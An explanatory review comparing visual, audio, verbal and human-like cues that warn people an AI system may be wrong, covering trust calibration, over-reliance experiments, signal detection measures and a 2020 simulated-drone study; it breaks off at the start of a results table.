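# Alerting people to an AI system's uncertainty: visual, audio, verbal and human-like cues compared

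## What a cue has to do, and the kinds of cue there are

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, read medical scans, plan routes and inspect equipment, usually for a person who makes the final decision. The systems are sometimes wrong, and people often follow them anyway. Designers can try to prevent this by adding a cue, meaning any signal that the AI may be wrong, such as a warning sign next to an answer, a falling beep, a sentence of caution or a doubtful look on a cartoon face. Research on these signals grew out of work on automation in aircraft, ships and factories, and chatbots have made it relevant to many more people. The main practical question is whether words work better than other signals, which is hard to answer clearly because a warning in words usually differs from a beep in several ways at once.

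### Trust, reliance and over-trust

Suppose Ana files her travel expenses with a phone app that reads the total from a photo of each receipt. The app reads 98 out of 100 totals correctly on clear receipts, but only 50 out of 100 on faded ones. Without the app, Ana reads about 90 out of 100 correctly on either kind.

Ana's trust is what she believes about the app. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Her reliance is what she does, in this case tapping "accept" without looking at the receipt. People often rely on what they trust, but they can also rely on something they don't trust. With eighty receipts and a deadline, Ana may accept totals she doesn't much believe. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on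 how people use AI advice, that someone can distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

Trust calibration means adjusting trust to the AI's actual reliability. Ana's trust is well calibrated if she believes the app on crisp receipts and doubts it on faded ones. Over-trust is the failure that cues are mostly there to correct, and Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, give it an exact form. They write $P_{auto}$ for the probability that the AI does a task correctly, $P_{trust}$ for the user's estimate of that probability, $P_{man}$ for the probability that the user would do the task correctly alone, and $\hat{P}_{man}$ for the user's own estimate of that. A user over-trusts when

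$$P_{trust} > \hat{P}_{man} \quad \text{and} \quad P_{man} > P_{auto}$$

that is, when the user thinks the AI is the better of the two and the user is in fact better. Under-trust reverses both inequalities. Ana over-trusts the app on faded receipts if she thinks it beats her there. If she believes that it never misreads a crisp one, she is mistaken too, but the mistake is harmless, since accepting is still her best policy, and the definition rightly ignores it.

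Okamura and Yamada chose this form partly because the first inequality can be inferred from behaviour. A user who hands over the task presumably expects the AI to do it better. This inference works well enough in an experiment, but it fails for Ana on deadline day, when she hands over the task to save time.

Raees and Papangelis instead define reliance for each piece of advice. Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. When the app misreads one crisp receipt and Ana accepts the total, she has over-relied in that case, although her general policy was sensible. A warning on every faded receipt can correct over-trust, but only a cue tied to the individual reading could catch an occasional misreading of a crisp one.

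### Why people need the alert

Over-reliance is usually unintended, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). People start with a generous view of the AI and seldom run into anything that corrects it. In *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) write that people who have not yet watched a machine at work commonly assume it is perfect, whereas they tend to watch a human stranger before trusting them. Trust in the machine drops quickly, but only once people see it make errors. Okamura and Yamada point out that trust changes only in response to new evidence, and someone who keeps relying on the AI collects none. For example, if Ana accepts every total, she never learns which ones were wrong.

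People who are unsure also warn their listeners by pausing or letting it show in their voice. AI systems rarely tell users how confident they are, and Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, studied what people assume when this information is missing. In the first of seven experiments, 113 volunteers each watched "another person" and a robot decide which of two patches of visual noise hid a faint striped pattern, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident each seemed. The same statistical model, fitted to real people's performance, generated both sets of choices. The robot's average rating was 54 and the person's was 46.

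Volunteers also took quick answers as a sign of confidence, and speed influenced them somewhat more when they were judging the robot. This inference is sound for people, but a computer's speed depends on its hardware and on how much it has to compute. A fast reply is therefore an undesigned cue that suggests confidence whether or not the answer deserves it. Colombatto and Fleming propose that systems could detect and flag such moments.

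The gap between machine and human remained when a faceless "computer algorithm" replaced the robot (57 against 48). It shrank to 63 against 59 in a quiz about which of two countries has more people, and the overall difference disappeared when the task was to name the emotion on a face. The source of the advice also affected what people did. When volunteers chose first and then saw advice, they reversed their choice more often if an algorithm disagreed with them than if a human did.

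To find the cause, Colombatto and Fleming had 57 people watch two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, and then showed both performing at 65%. The algorithm with the better record still seemed more confident, by 59 to 55, so beliefs about accuracy do affect how confident an algorithm seems. But four points is less than half the gap in the first three experiments. Either a short look at each algorithm creates only a weak belief about its accuracy, or something else contributes too. Colombatto and Fleming suspect a general tendency to see machines as confident. The gap also narrowed as volunteers watched for longer. The experiments, registered between December 2022 and September 2024, used simple agents, so the size of the effect with today's conversational systems is unknown.

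Misreading an AI would do less harm if people kept their own doubts. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether they do in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions, and a language model called Step 3.5 Flash, so that the AI's advice was almost always wrong. For example, when asked what Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, the model answered a 2007 Fiat 500 and added remarks on how the car suits her, but she actually drives a Toyota Aygo.

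Without AI, participants declined 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in a repeat of it. When they could ask the AI, they declined 6% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without participants asking for it, like a search engine's summary, and they declined 1% of questions instead of 35%. Across the conditions with no money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. One experiment also recorded confidence, which rose on average from 30 to 76 out of 100.

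Three of the experiments paid some participants ten cents for a right answer and deducted ten for a wrong one, with no penalty for declining. In the version that repeated this rule beside every question, people with access to AI asked for advice less often (4.5 times in six, down from 5.3), answered 16% of the questions correctly, up from 11%, and declined 8%, up from 2%. People without AI who faced the same payments declined 41%. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI access changes people's willingness to hold back an answer but not their ability to do so. If so, a cue could prompt people to use that ability, though the experiments did not include one.

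The numbers call for caution mainly because the AI was nearly always wrong, which is unusual. If an AI were usually right, it would be partly sensible for people using it to say "I don't know" less often, but Marcoccia and colleagues say they have not tested that case. Stronger models did better on the same questions in mid-2026, though all three that the researchers tried got the question about Monica's car wrong.

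### Four kinds of cue

Okamura and Yamada designed four cues, each of a different kind, for an experiment in which a simulated drone inspected roads for potholes. Their set is a useful starting point.

A visual cue is something a person sees but does not read, such as a colour, a bar or a sign. The drone study used a red warning triangle standing on its point. An audio cue is a sound other than speech. The study used a tone that slides down from 400 to 250 hertz, because earlier work had linked falling tones to low confidence. A verbal cue uses words, written or spoken. In the study, a small balloon on the drone screen read "This choice might not be a good idea." A human-like cue, which researchers also call anthropomorphic, borrows a human expression, such as a shrug or a questioning tone. The study used an animated drone whose cartoon eyes showed its state.

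The four labels are useful, but they overlap because they classify cues in different ways. "Visual" and "audio" refer to a sense. "Verbal" refers to language, but people saw the words in the balloon, as they did the triangle, so those words were visual too. "Human-like" refers to a resemblance, which a picture, a voice or a turn of phrase can have. When a voice assistant begins an answer with "I'm not sure, but", the cue is audio, verbal and human-like at once.

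It is better to describe any cue by three properties: its channel (sight or hearing), its message (what a person can learn from it) and its human-likeness.

| Cue | Channel | Message | Human-like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | Eye | Something needs attention | No |
| Falling tone | Ear | The AI's confidence is low, for a listener who knows the convention | Barely |
| Balloon: "This choice might not be a good idea" | Eye | The user's choice is doubtful | Slightly, since it reads like a person's advice |
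| Drone with cartoon eyes | Eye | The drone is in a good or a bad state | Yes |
| Bar at 50% | Eye | How often the AI is right at present | No |
| Spoken "I'm not sure, but" | Ear | This particular answer is doubtful | Yes |

If the balloon beat the triangle in a test, the reason might be that people respond better to language. It might equally be that people could tell from the balloon, but not from the triangle, that their choice was the problem. In that case, a triangle whose meaning users had learned beforehand could do as well. The two explanations lead to different designs. Even the balloon and the tone differ in meaning, since the balloon is about the user's decision and the tone is about the AI.

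One channel can carry very different messages. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), a voice assistant warned people about faults on four delivery drones, not about its own errors. An alert could be "drone 3, battery low", just "battery low", or a beep when the assistant had no speaking time left. The full version takes 1.5 to 3 times as long to speak as the short one, but the short one is enough only for a listener who already has reason to expect trouble with drone 3. A cue's message therefore depends partly on what its audience already knows, which makes it hard to give cues a fixed ranking.

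### From noticing a cue to acting on it

A cue improves a decision only if the person notices it, understands it, and knows what to do instead of accepting the AI's answer. Okamura and Yamada took much the same list from earlier research on warnings, where the aims are to attract attention, elicit knowledge and enable compliance. Ana's app could fail her at any of these points. She may miss the beep because her phone is on silent, mistake a red triangle for a low-battery warning, or understand that the total is doubtful but be unable to check it because she has thrown the receipt away.

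A cue's channel probably matters most for whether people notice it. A sound reaches someone who is looking elsewhere and a small sign does not, but people can stop noticing either once it is familiar, and the small print under a chatbot's answers is an obvious example. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, varied the position and weight of such disclaimers in a survey of 52 people and found no reliable effect on how much they said the disclaimer had influenced them. The survey is small and its measure is shaky, since people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5. The written comments are more interesting because they show how people understood the warning. Some respondents noticed it but drew the opposite conclusion from the one intended. They took it as a sign that the AI was honest and aware of its limits, and one reported more confidence in the information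 because of it.

Designers most easily leave out the step of helping people know what to do. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 people either a standard one-line disclaimer or a series of cards on the risks of using language models for health information. Some sets of cards were specific to health, and some explained how the models produce errors. The cards lowered trust moderately (by 0.45 standard deviations), and the health-specific ones lowered it further. Overall, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on the AI. Compared with those who saw only the disclaimer, participants who knew more about AI gained confidence, while those with little interest in analytical thinking lost some.

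Zhou and colleagues asked people how confident they felt but did not observe their decisions. They also gave the warning once, in advance, whereas most cues accompany a particular answer. Still, the result fits earlier research on health communication. They cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they came with advice on how to respond. A warning that lowers trust without offering such advice may just drive people away from a tool that would have helped them.

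The right advice depends on the alternatives a person has. Ana can read the receipt, so "check the total" is all she needs. The film-quiz participants had nothing to check and got just over a quarter of the answers right without AI, so for most of them the best response to a warning would have been "I don't know".

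## How to measure whether a cue alerts people to AI errors

To measure whether a cue alerts people to AI errors, researchers have to record what people do when the AI is right separately from what they do when it is wrong. Counting only how often people go against the AI would show when they ignore a cue. But a cue that led people to reject everything, including correct answers, would look successful. Researchers can use signal detection theory to calculate two scores from the separate records, one for how well a person tells right advice from wrong and one for how readily they accept advice of any quality.

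### Signal detection theory

Psychologists first used signal detection theory to study perception, for example whether a listener can hear a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example from medicine. In 1949 the president of a radiologists' society pointed out that radiologists sometimes read the same X-ray differently. His colleagues later discovered that part of the disagreement came from how willing each of them was to call an image abnormal, so two radiologists who were equally good at detecting abnormalities could still disagree.

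In the same way, each total that Ana's expenses app reads looks more or less believable to her. Correct totals look more believable on average than misread ones, but the two groups overlap, because a misread total can be plausible and a correct one can look odd. Ana accepts a total if its believability is above some threshold, which the theory calls the criterion.

The standard version of the theory assumes that believability follows a bell curve for wrong advice and another of the same width for right advice. With the standard deviation as the unit and the wrong-advice curve centred at 0, the right-advice curve is centred at $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is the person's sensitivity. If $d'$ is 0, the curves coincide and the person cannot tell right advice from wrong.

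Nobody can observe believability directly, but $d'$ follows from two rates that anyone can count. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call it a hit when a person accepts right advice and a false alarm when a person accepts wrong advice. Let $H$ be the share of right advice that the person accepts, $F$ the share of wrong advice that the person accepts, and $k$ the position of the threshold. The function $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that $z(0.5)=0$, $z(0.84)\approx 1$ and $z(0.16)\approx -1$. The part of the wrong-advice curve above the threshold is $F$, which means that $z(F) = -k$. For the right-advice curve, $z(H) = d' - k$. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

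$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The neutral place for the threshold is halfway between the two centres, at $d'/2$. The criterion score $c$ is the distance of the actual threshold from that point:

$$c = k - \frac{d'}{2} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The person leans towards accepting advice when $c$ is negative and towards rejecting it when $c$ is positive. At $c = 0$, the share of right advice the person rejects equals the share of wrong advice they accept. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning.

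Calling acceptance of right advice the hit may seem backwards when the topic is error detection. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat human oversight as the job of detecting inaccurate or unfair outputs, and on that view the natural hit is to reject a wrong output. The choice makes no difference to $d'$. If rejecting wrong advice is the hit, the hit rate becomes $1-F$ and the false alarm rate, which now counts right advice rejected, becomes $1-H$. Since $z(1-p) = -z(p)$,

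$$z(1-F) - z(1-H) = -z(F) + z(H) = d'$$

Only $c$ changes, and only in its sign.

### A worked example

Suppose Ana has 100 receipts, 21 crisp and 79 faded. Given its record on each kind, the app will read about 60 of them correctly and 40 wrongly. Suppose also that the app has three versions. The first gives no cue. The second shows a blanket warning, "totals may be wrong", next to every reading. The third shows an informative cue, a mark that appears mostly on wrong readings. Ana makes a good decision when she accepts a correct reading or rejects a wrong one.

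| | No cue | Blanket warning | Informative cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right readings accepted (of 60) | 54 | 42 | 51 |
| Wrong readings accepted (of 40) | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Readings rejected (of 100) | 14 | 38 | 37 |
| Good decisions (of 100) | 62 | 62 | 79 |
| $d'$ | 0.44 | 0.52 | 1.56 |
| $c$ | −1.06 | −0.26 | −0.26 |

Without a cue, $H = 54/60 = 0.90$ and $F = 32/40 = 0.80$. The $z$ values are 1.28 and 0.84, so $d' = 0.44$ and $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(2.12) = -1.06$. Ana accepts 86 of the 100 readings and barely distinguishes good ones from bad. With the informative cue, the $z$ values are 1.04 and −0.52, so $d' = 1.56$.

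Ana rejects 38 readings with the blanket warning and 37 with the informative cue, and her $c$ is the same with both. How often she relies on the app therefore doesn't show which cue works better. The blanket warning only makes her warier of every reading, so she gives up 12 right readings to avoid 12 wrong ones. With the informative cue, she gives up 3 right readings and avoids 20 wrong ones.

Stanislaw and Todorov convert $d'$ to a probability that is easier to picture. $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the inverse of $z$, is the chance that someone shown one correct and one incorrect item side by side would pick the correct one. For Ana, this is 62% without a cue, 64% with the blanket warning and 87% with the informative cue.

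Simpler scores mix her discernment with her caution. The difference $H - F$, for example, doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points when the blanket warning appears, although her ability to tell readings apart has hardly changed. Confusing the two can lead to the wrong remedy. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items late in a shift. Stanislaw and Todorov note that this is usually because the inspectors' criterion changes, so a remedy for tired eyes would not address the problem.

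A change in $c$ can still help, depending on what the person does after rejecting the advice. Ana reads receipts correctly nine times out of ten. If she checks every receipt that she rejects, she gets about 67 totals right without a cue, 76 with the blanket warning and 84 with the informative cue. The blanket warning helps here because the app makes so many errors on this pile that almost any extra caution is useful. With 100 crisp receipts, on which the app makes only two errors, the same caution would make her reread about 30 receipts and get slightly fewer totals right.

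Berger and colleagues derive the general rule from a mathematical model. A neutral $c$ is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, a negative $c$ when the AI is more accurate, and a positive $c$ when the person is more accurate. In one of their datasets, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, and the AI did so with 87%. People accepted too little of the AI's advice, so a blanket warning would presumably have made their results worse.

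### Three quantities that papers call sensitivity

Many studies of AI advice report a $d'$, but they do not all measure the same thing, because they differ in what counts as the signal and who is detecting it.

An AI that detects things has its own $d'$. Okamura and Yamada gave their simulated drone a $d'$ of 1.8 for potholes in good weather and 0.1 in bad weather, when its reports were close to guesswork. A cue to the user cannot change this $d'$, because it measures the AI's performance.

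The human-AI team also has a $d'$ on the task. Okamura and Yamada use this $d'$ to compare their cues in the drone study, where a hit is a reported pothole that really exists, whether the drone or the participant did the inspecting. In bad weather, it was 0.92 with the worded cue and 0.38 with no cue. This $d'$ measures how good the final result is, but not whether participants can tell the drone's right reports from its wrong ones. A participant who always inspected manually would score as well as a person can by eye in fog, even without that ability. Participants had no chance to show the ability, because they chose between automatic and manual inspection before they saw the drone's answer.

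Ana's table gives the person's own $d'$ in accepting or rejecting advice. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) call this $d'$ "trust calibration" in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. In their study, students identified 96 ships through a simulated periscope and could accept or reject an assistant's advice on each. Their $d'$ was much higher when the assistant's tone of voice marked its doubtful answers. Of the three quantities, this one comes closest to measuring whether a cue alerts people to errors.

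Even this $d'$ needs a baseline, because people may know the answer themselves and so agree with the AI more often when it is right. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Every face came with guidance that was wrong half the time. Some participants were told the guidance came from an AI, and others that it came from humans. The paper's $d'$ measures how well participants told real faces from synthetic ones, but the paper also reports how often their answers matched the guidance. With AI guidance, answers matched in an average of 30.5 of the 40 cases where it was right and 17.9 of the 40 where it was wrong. The researchers conclude that participants used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful.

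Signal detection theory suggests a less flattering explanation, that the guidance made people agree with it more often whether it was right or wrong, without helping them tell when it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.85 and a $c$ of about −0.29. In an earlier study, people who judged such faces without guidance were right about 67% of the time. Someone equally accurate who never looked at the guidance would still agree with it 67% of the time when it was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a $d'$ of 0.88 and a $c$ of 0. The calculation is rough because it uses group averages, but it shows why a $d'$ for accepting advice means little unless we also know how people perform without the advice or without the cue.

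### Why a handful of trials is not enough

A $d'$ calculated from a few decisions is unstable, mainly because the hit and false-alarm rates used to calculate it can take only a few values. In the drone study, each participant's bad-weather score is based on six checkpoints. A third of the checkpoints on the whole route had potholes, so for a typical participant about two of those six would have one. With two potholes, the hit rate can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

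Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, calculated how much estimates of $d'$ vary by chance. For a person whose true $d'$ is 1.0, an estimate from eight items of each kind has a standard deviation of about 0.7, and one from 64 of each kind about 0.24. By a standard approximation that Miller checks, Ana's scores, each from 100 readings, have a standard error of about 0.3. The difference between 0.44 and 0.52 could therefore easily be due to chance, but the difference between 0.52 and 1.56 is probably real.

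Perfect scores cause a further problem. If Ana accepts all eight of eight right readings, $H$ is 1 and $z(1)$ is infinite. Researchers commonly use one of two remedies. The log-linear correction adds half an item to each count and one to each total:

$$H^* = \frac{\text{hits} + 0.5}{N_{\text{right}} + 1}, \qquad F^* = \frac{\text{false alarms} + 0.5}{N_{\text{wrong}} + 1}$$

If Ana accepts all eight right readings and one of eight wrong ones, the corrected rates are 8.5/9 and 1.5/9, and $d'$ is 2.56. The alternative, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe as the most common remedy, changes only rates of 1 or 0. It counts eight out of eight as 7.5 out of eight, and none out of eight as 0.5 out of eight. For the same decisions, it gives a $d'$ of 2.68.

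*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared the two rules in simulations of 10,000 experiments per setting. The log-linear rule was usually closer to the true value and always underestimated it, while the other rule could err in either direction. Supporters of the log-linear rule recommend applying it to every participant's data so that all are treated the same. But *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used the log-linear formula only where a rate was 0 or 1.

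With few trials, the rule for handling perfect scores can affect $d'$ more than people's behaviour does. Miller considered eight items of each kind and a true $d'$ of 2.5. Adjusting extreme counts by half an item gave an average estimate of 2.4 and a highest possible score of 3.1. Discarding perfect scores gave 1.9 and 2.3, and adjusting by 0.0001 of an item gave 4.6 and 8.4. Carter and colleagues averaged $d'$ over blocks of 16 ships, roughly eight with right advice and eight with wrong, and one group averaged 3.85 in the last block. Neither the half-item adjustment nor discarding perfect scores allows a $d'$ that high from 16 trials, so they must have handled perfect scores some other way. Their groups can still be compared with one another, but their $d'$ values can't be compared with those from other studies.

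Averaging over many participants reduces random error but not these distortions. Hautus found that estimates fall furthest below the truth when people say yes to almost everything. In one simulation with a true $d'$ of 1 and a false alarm rate of 95%, the average estimate from 100 trials was only 0.56 when only extreme rates were adjusted. People who over-trust an AI also say yes to almost everything. A cue that only makes them more cautious can reduce this underestimate, so their measured $d'$ can rise even though they are no better at spotting errors.

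Unequal numbers of trials can also create false differences in sensitivity. Miller simulated experiments in which everyone had the same sensitivity, but half the people had 20 trials of each kind and the other half had 80. The group with fewer trials scored significantly better on a standard test in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. A cue that slows people down under a time limit could cause this mismatch in trial numbers.

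Miller judged that 50 to 100 trials of each kind are probably enough if $d'$ is below 3. With AI advice, wrong advice is usually the scarce kind. If an AI is right 95% of the time, 100 pieces of advice include only five errors, and researchers must estimate $F$ from those five. This is one reason to test people with an unusually bad AI, such as the advisers Carter and Pearson used, which were wrong half the time, though people may treat such an adviser differently from a good one. Hautus suggests getting more information from each trial by asking for a rating instead of a yes or no. If Ana rates each total from "surely wrong" to "surely right", every step on the scale serves as a separate threshold. Ratings also allow researchers to test whether the two bell curves have the same width, which they cannot do with yes-or-no answers. If the widths differ, $d'$ shifts whenever $c$ does.

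### Other measures and what they miss

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and found little agreement on how to measure this. The most common measure, used in 16 of them, was the accuracy of the final decisions. Accuracy is what most people care about, but it depends heavily on how good the AI is. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a person who accepts all its answers is also right 95% of the time.

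Trust questionnaires measure people's attitudes, which matter because people may abandon a tool they dislike, but they are a weak guide to whether people catch errors. In the periscope study, scores on a trust questionnaire correlated with $d'$ at only 0.36, and the correlation was zero in the group whose assistant varied its tone at random. In some questionnaires, people report whether their own trust is well calibrated. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) uses this method and makes clear that it measures perceived calibration, not actual calibration. Someone who over-trusts an AI without knowing it would give the same confident answer as someone whose trust is accurate.

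Agreement rates measure how often people's decisions match the AI's, and switch rates measure how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice. Eight of the 22 studies used each measure. Neither accounts for whether the advice was right, so both have the same problem as counting Ana's 38 and 37 rejections. The manual rate, the share of tasks that people do themselves, has the same limitation, but it suits the drone experiment better than most because manual inspection was the better choice at every checkpoint in bad weather.

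Over-reliance and under-reliance rates measure responses to wrong and right advice separately. In Ana's case, over-reliance is $F$, which falls from 80% without a cue to 50% with the blanket warning and 30% with the informative cue. Under-reliance is $1-H$, which rises from 10% to 30% and 15%, respectively. Together, the two rates contain all the information in $d'$ and $c$, and they are easier to explain to a manager. But researchers often report only one. Thirteen of the studies measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance, so at least five left out under-reliance, the error that a blanket warning increases.

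Two newer measures require people to answer before they see the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance, used in ten of the studies, measures how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance, used in nine, measures how often people kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Both are meant to leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed, since agreement does not show that the person judged the advice.

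Leaving out cases where people initially agreed with the AI can reverse the conclusion. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 34% of its right advice and 20% of its wrong advice. Those rates give a $d'$ of about 0.43 and a $c$ of about +0.63, so people appear to accept too little advice. If we add back the cases of initial agreement and assume people kept their answers, they accepted about 82% of right advice and 55% of wrong advice. This gives a $d'$ of about 0.8 and a $c$ of about −0.5, so people appear to accept too much.

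Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on how people use the AI. The disagreement measures apply to a radiologist who reads the scan before looking at the AI's opinion. They don't apply to Ana, who sees the app's total before she looks at the receipt, or to most people who ask a chatbot a question. For them it makes more sense to count all the advice and compare the result with a group that gets no cue. Counting only disagreements also worsens the shortage of trials, because wrong advice that contradicted the person's first answer made up only 13% of all cases in the pooled data.

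### Whether the AI's doubts are any good

A cue about the AI's confidence can help only if the AI can assign confidence scores that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this ability metacognitive sensitivity. An AI can be well calibrated on average without it. For example, an app that reports 70% confidence in every total and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which totals to check.

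Li and Steyvers show that a less accurate AI can sometimes support better decisions if it has more metacognitive sensitivity. For example, a person who gets 60% of questions right alone will get 80% right by accepting every answer from an AI that is 80% accurate but equally confident throughout. Another AI is right only 70% of the time, but in every 100 answers it flags 25 of its 30 errors, along with five correct answers. The person gets 65 right by accepting the 70 unflagged answers and about 18 more by answering the 30 flagged questions alone, for a total of 83. In Li and Steyvers' experiment with people, greater metacognitive sensitivity in the AI also improved decisions.

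Measuring the AI's sensitivity as well as the person's helps to show why a cue works poorly. If the app flags 28 of its 40 wrong readings and nine of its 60 right ones, Ana's results with the informative cue match those of someone who rejects exactly the flagged readings. In that case the cue has conveyed all the information the app has about its errors, and only a better app could improve her results. If the app had instead flagged 38 of the wrong readings and three of the right ones, following the flags would have given her a $d'$ of 3.29. Her score of 1.56 would then mean that she had missed or misunderstood many of the flags, and a different cue could help a great deal.

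Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that people often trust an AI more when it reports high confidence, even when its information is wrong. They argue that to decide when to follow an AI, users need a measure of how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

People differ in how well they judge their own accuracy. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, volunteers judged patterns of moving dots, stated their confidence and then made a final decision with advice. Those who judged their own accuracy better came closer to making the best possible use of the advice. When a cue marks an AI's answer as doubtful, people must still decide whether their own answer is more reliable, so those who judge their own accuracy poorly may gain little even from an accurate warning.

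## The four cues tested against each other: the 2020 drone experiment

Okamura and Yamada tested all four kinds of cue on the same task, with the same AI and the same rule for when to give a cue. The verbal cue worked best. The size of its advantage and the reason for it depend on what participants were doing when they received a cue, because the task limited the effect any cue could have.

### The task and the storm

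Participants steered a simulated drone along a road in a web browser and looked for potholes. The route had 30 checkpoints, ten of them with potholes, and the goal was to inspect 22 checkpoints within eight and a half minutes. Near each checkpoint, participants chose "Auto" or "Manual" in a pop-up message. If they clicked Auto, the drone's verdict appeared for three seconds beside a photograph of the road. If they clicked Manual, they saw only the photograph and had to decide whether it showed a pothole, which looked like an irregular dark brown patch.

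Participants never learned whether a report was correct. Okamura and Yamada left out this feedback because a real inspection system wouldn't know the right answer either. Participants could still notice the drone's mistakes by comparing its judgment with the photograph, but only after choosing Auto and within three seconds.

The instructions said that people get about 75% of manual inspections right on average. They described the drone as very reliable, though weather and sunlight could affect it. An indicator at the bottom left of the screen showed the drone's current reliability throughout the flight. Participants completed three practice checkpoints and then six in good weather, where the drone was right 90% of the time. Then thunder began, the screen turned dark and foggy, and the drone's accuracy fell to 50%.

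That is worse than it sounds because only a third of the checkpoints on the route had potholes, so someone who always reported "no pothole" would be right about two-thirds of the time.

People coped with the storm much better than the drone did. Participants who inspected manually were right 81% of the time in good weather and 86% in the storm, a difference small enough to be chance. Okamura and Yamada had expected people to cope, because earlier studies had found that people recognise blurred or noisy pictures better than image-recognition software does. The 86% comes only from people who chose to inspect manually, and they may have been more capable than the others. *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020) describes a later check in which people who had to inspect every checkpoint themselves in bad weather scored 79%. Both figures are far above the drone's 50%,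 so the most accurate strategy was to use Auto in good weather and Manual in the storm.

### How the program detected over-trust

Okamura and Yamada define over-trust as users thinking the AI is better than they are when they are in fact better. The program took a click on Auto as a sign that the user thought the AI was better. It didn't have to work out who was actually better, because the researchers controlled the weather and had fixed in advance that users were better in the storm but not in good weather. It therefore counted every click on Auto in the storm as a sign of over-trust.

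One such click was not enough to trigger a cue. The program kept a marker for each checkpoint, $OT[i]$, which was 1 if the participant chose Auto there during the storm and 0 otherwise. It presented a cue at checkpoint $i$ when

$$OT[i] = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad OT[i-1] + OT[i-2] \geq 1$$

that is, when the participant had just chosen Auto and had also done so at one or both of the two checkpoints before. Someone who chose Auto, Manual and Auto at the tenth, eleventh and twelfth checkpoints would get a cue at the twelfth. Someone who inspected two checkpoints manually and then went back to Auto would get no cue for that first relapse.

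The cue came right after the click on Auto, and Okamura and Yamada describe no way to undo the click, so the cue could change only what people did at later checkpoints. The cue also did not depend on whether the drone's next report was right. The drone was right half the time in the storm, so about half of the cues accompanied a correct report.

The published account is inconsistent about when cues could start. Under the printed rule, a participant who chose Auto at the seventh and eighth checkpoints, the first two in the storm, would get a cue at the eighth. According to the text, no cues appeared from the seventh checkpoint to the ninth, but the results list cues at the ninth. Okamura and Yamada compared the groups on the tenth to fifteenth checkpoints, which they call the bad weather period.

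In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) object that the rule only counts wrong choices. It leaves out what a person has learned, such as which kind of task they saw the AI fail on, even though a failure probably affects reliance more on similar tasks than on different ones. This omission matters less for potholes, which are much alike, than it would for an assistant with many different jobs.

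A more basic difficulty is that applying the rule requires knowing whether the person or the AI is currently performing better. Okamura and Yamada suggest estimating the AI's reliability from its sensors and algorithms, and the person's from practice runs. But if a system can detect that it is doing worse than its user, its designers could have it switch itself off. In this experiment, disabling the Auto button during the storm would have raised accuracy to roughly the level of manual inspection. Okamura argues that the system should only suggest a change because the human is responsible for the outcome and should make the final decision.

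### The cues as participants met them

Each participant got either no cue or one of four cues throughout: the red inverted triangle, the tone falling from 400 to 250 hertz, the balloon reading "This choice might not be a good idea", or the animated drone with cartoon eyes. Okamura's dissertation describes the drone's expression as an unhappy face.

The tone played once, and the other three cues appeared near the Auto button for two seconds. According to the dissertation, all four were meant to notify people, not to inform them about the system, so none mentioned the storm or the drone's accuracy. The indicator already showed those facts, and the cues were meant to make people look at it again.

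### What changed, and for whom

Okamura and Yamada predicted that cues would raise the manual rate when people over-trusted the drone, and would improve performance. The article prints the first prediction reversed, and the dissertation corrects it. The results below cover the 116 participants who inspected at least 15 checkpoints. Team $d'$ measures how well the person and drone together distinguished roads with potholes from roads without.

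| Group | People | Manual rate, good weather | Manual rate, storm | Team $d'$, storm | Accuracy, storm |
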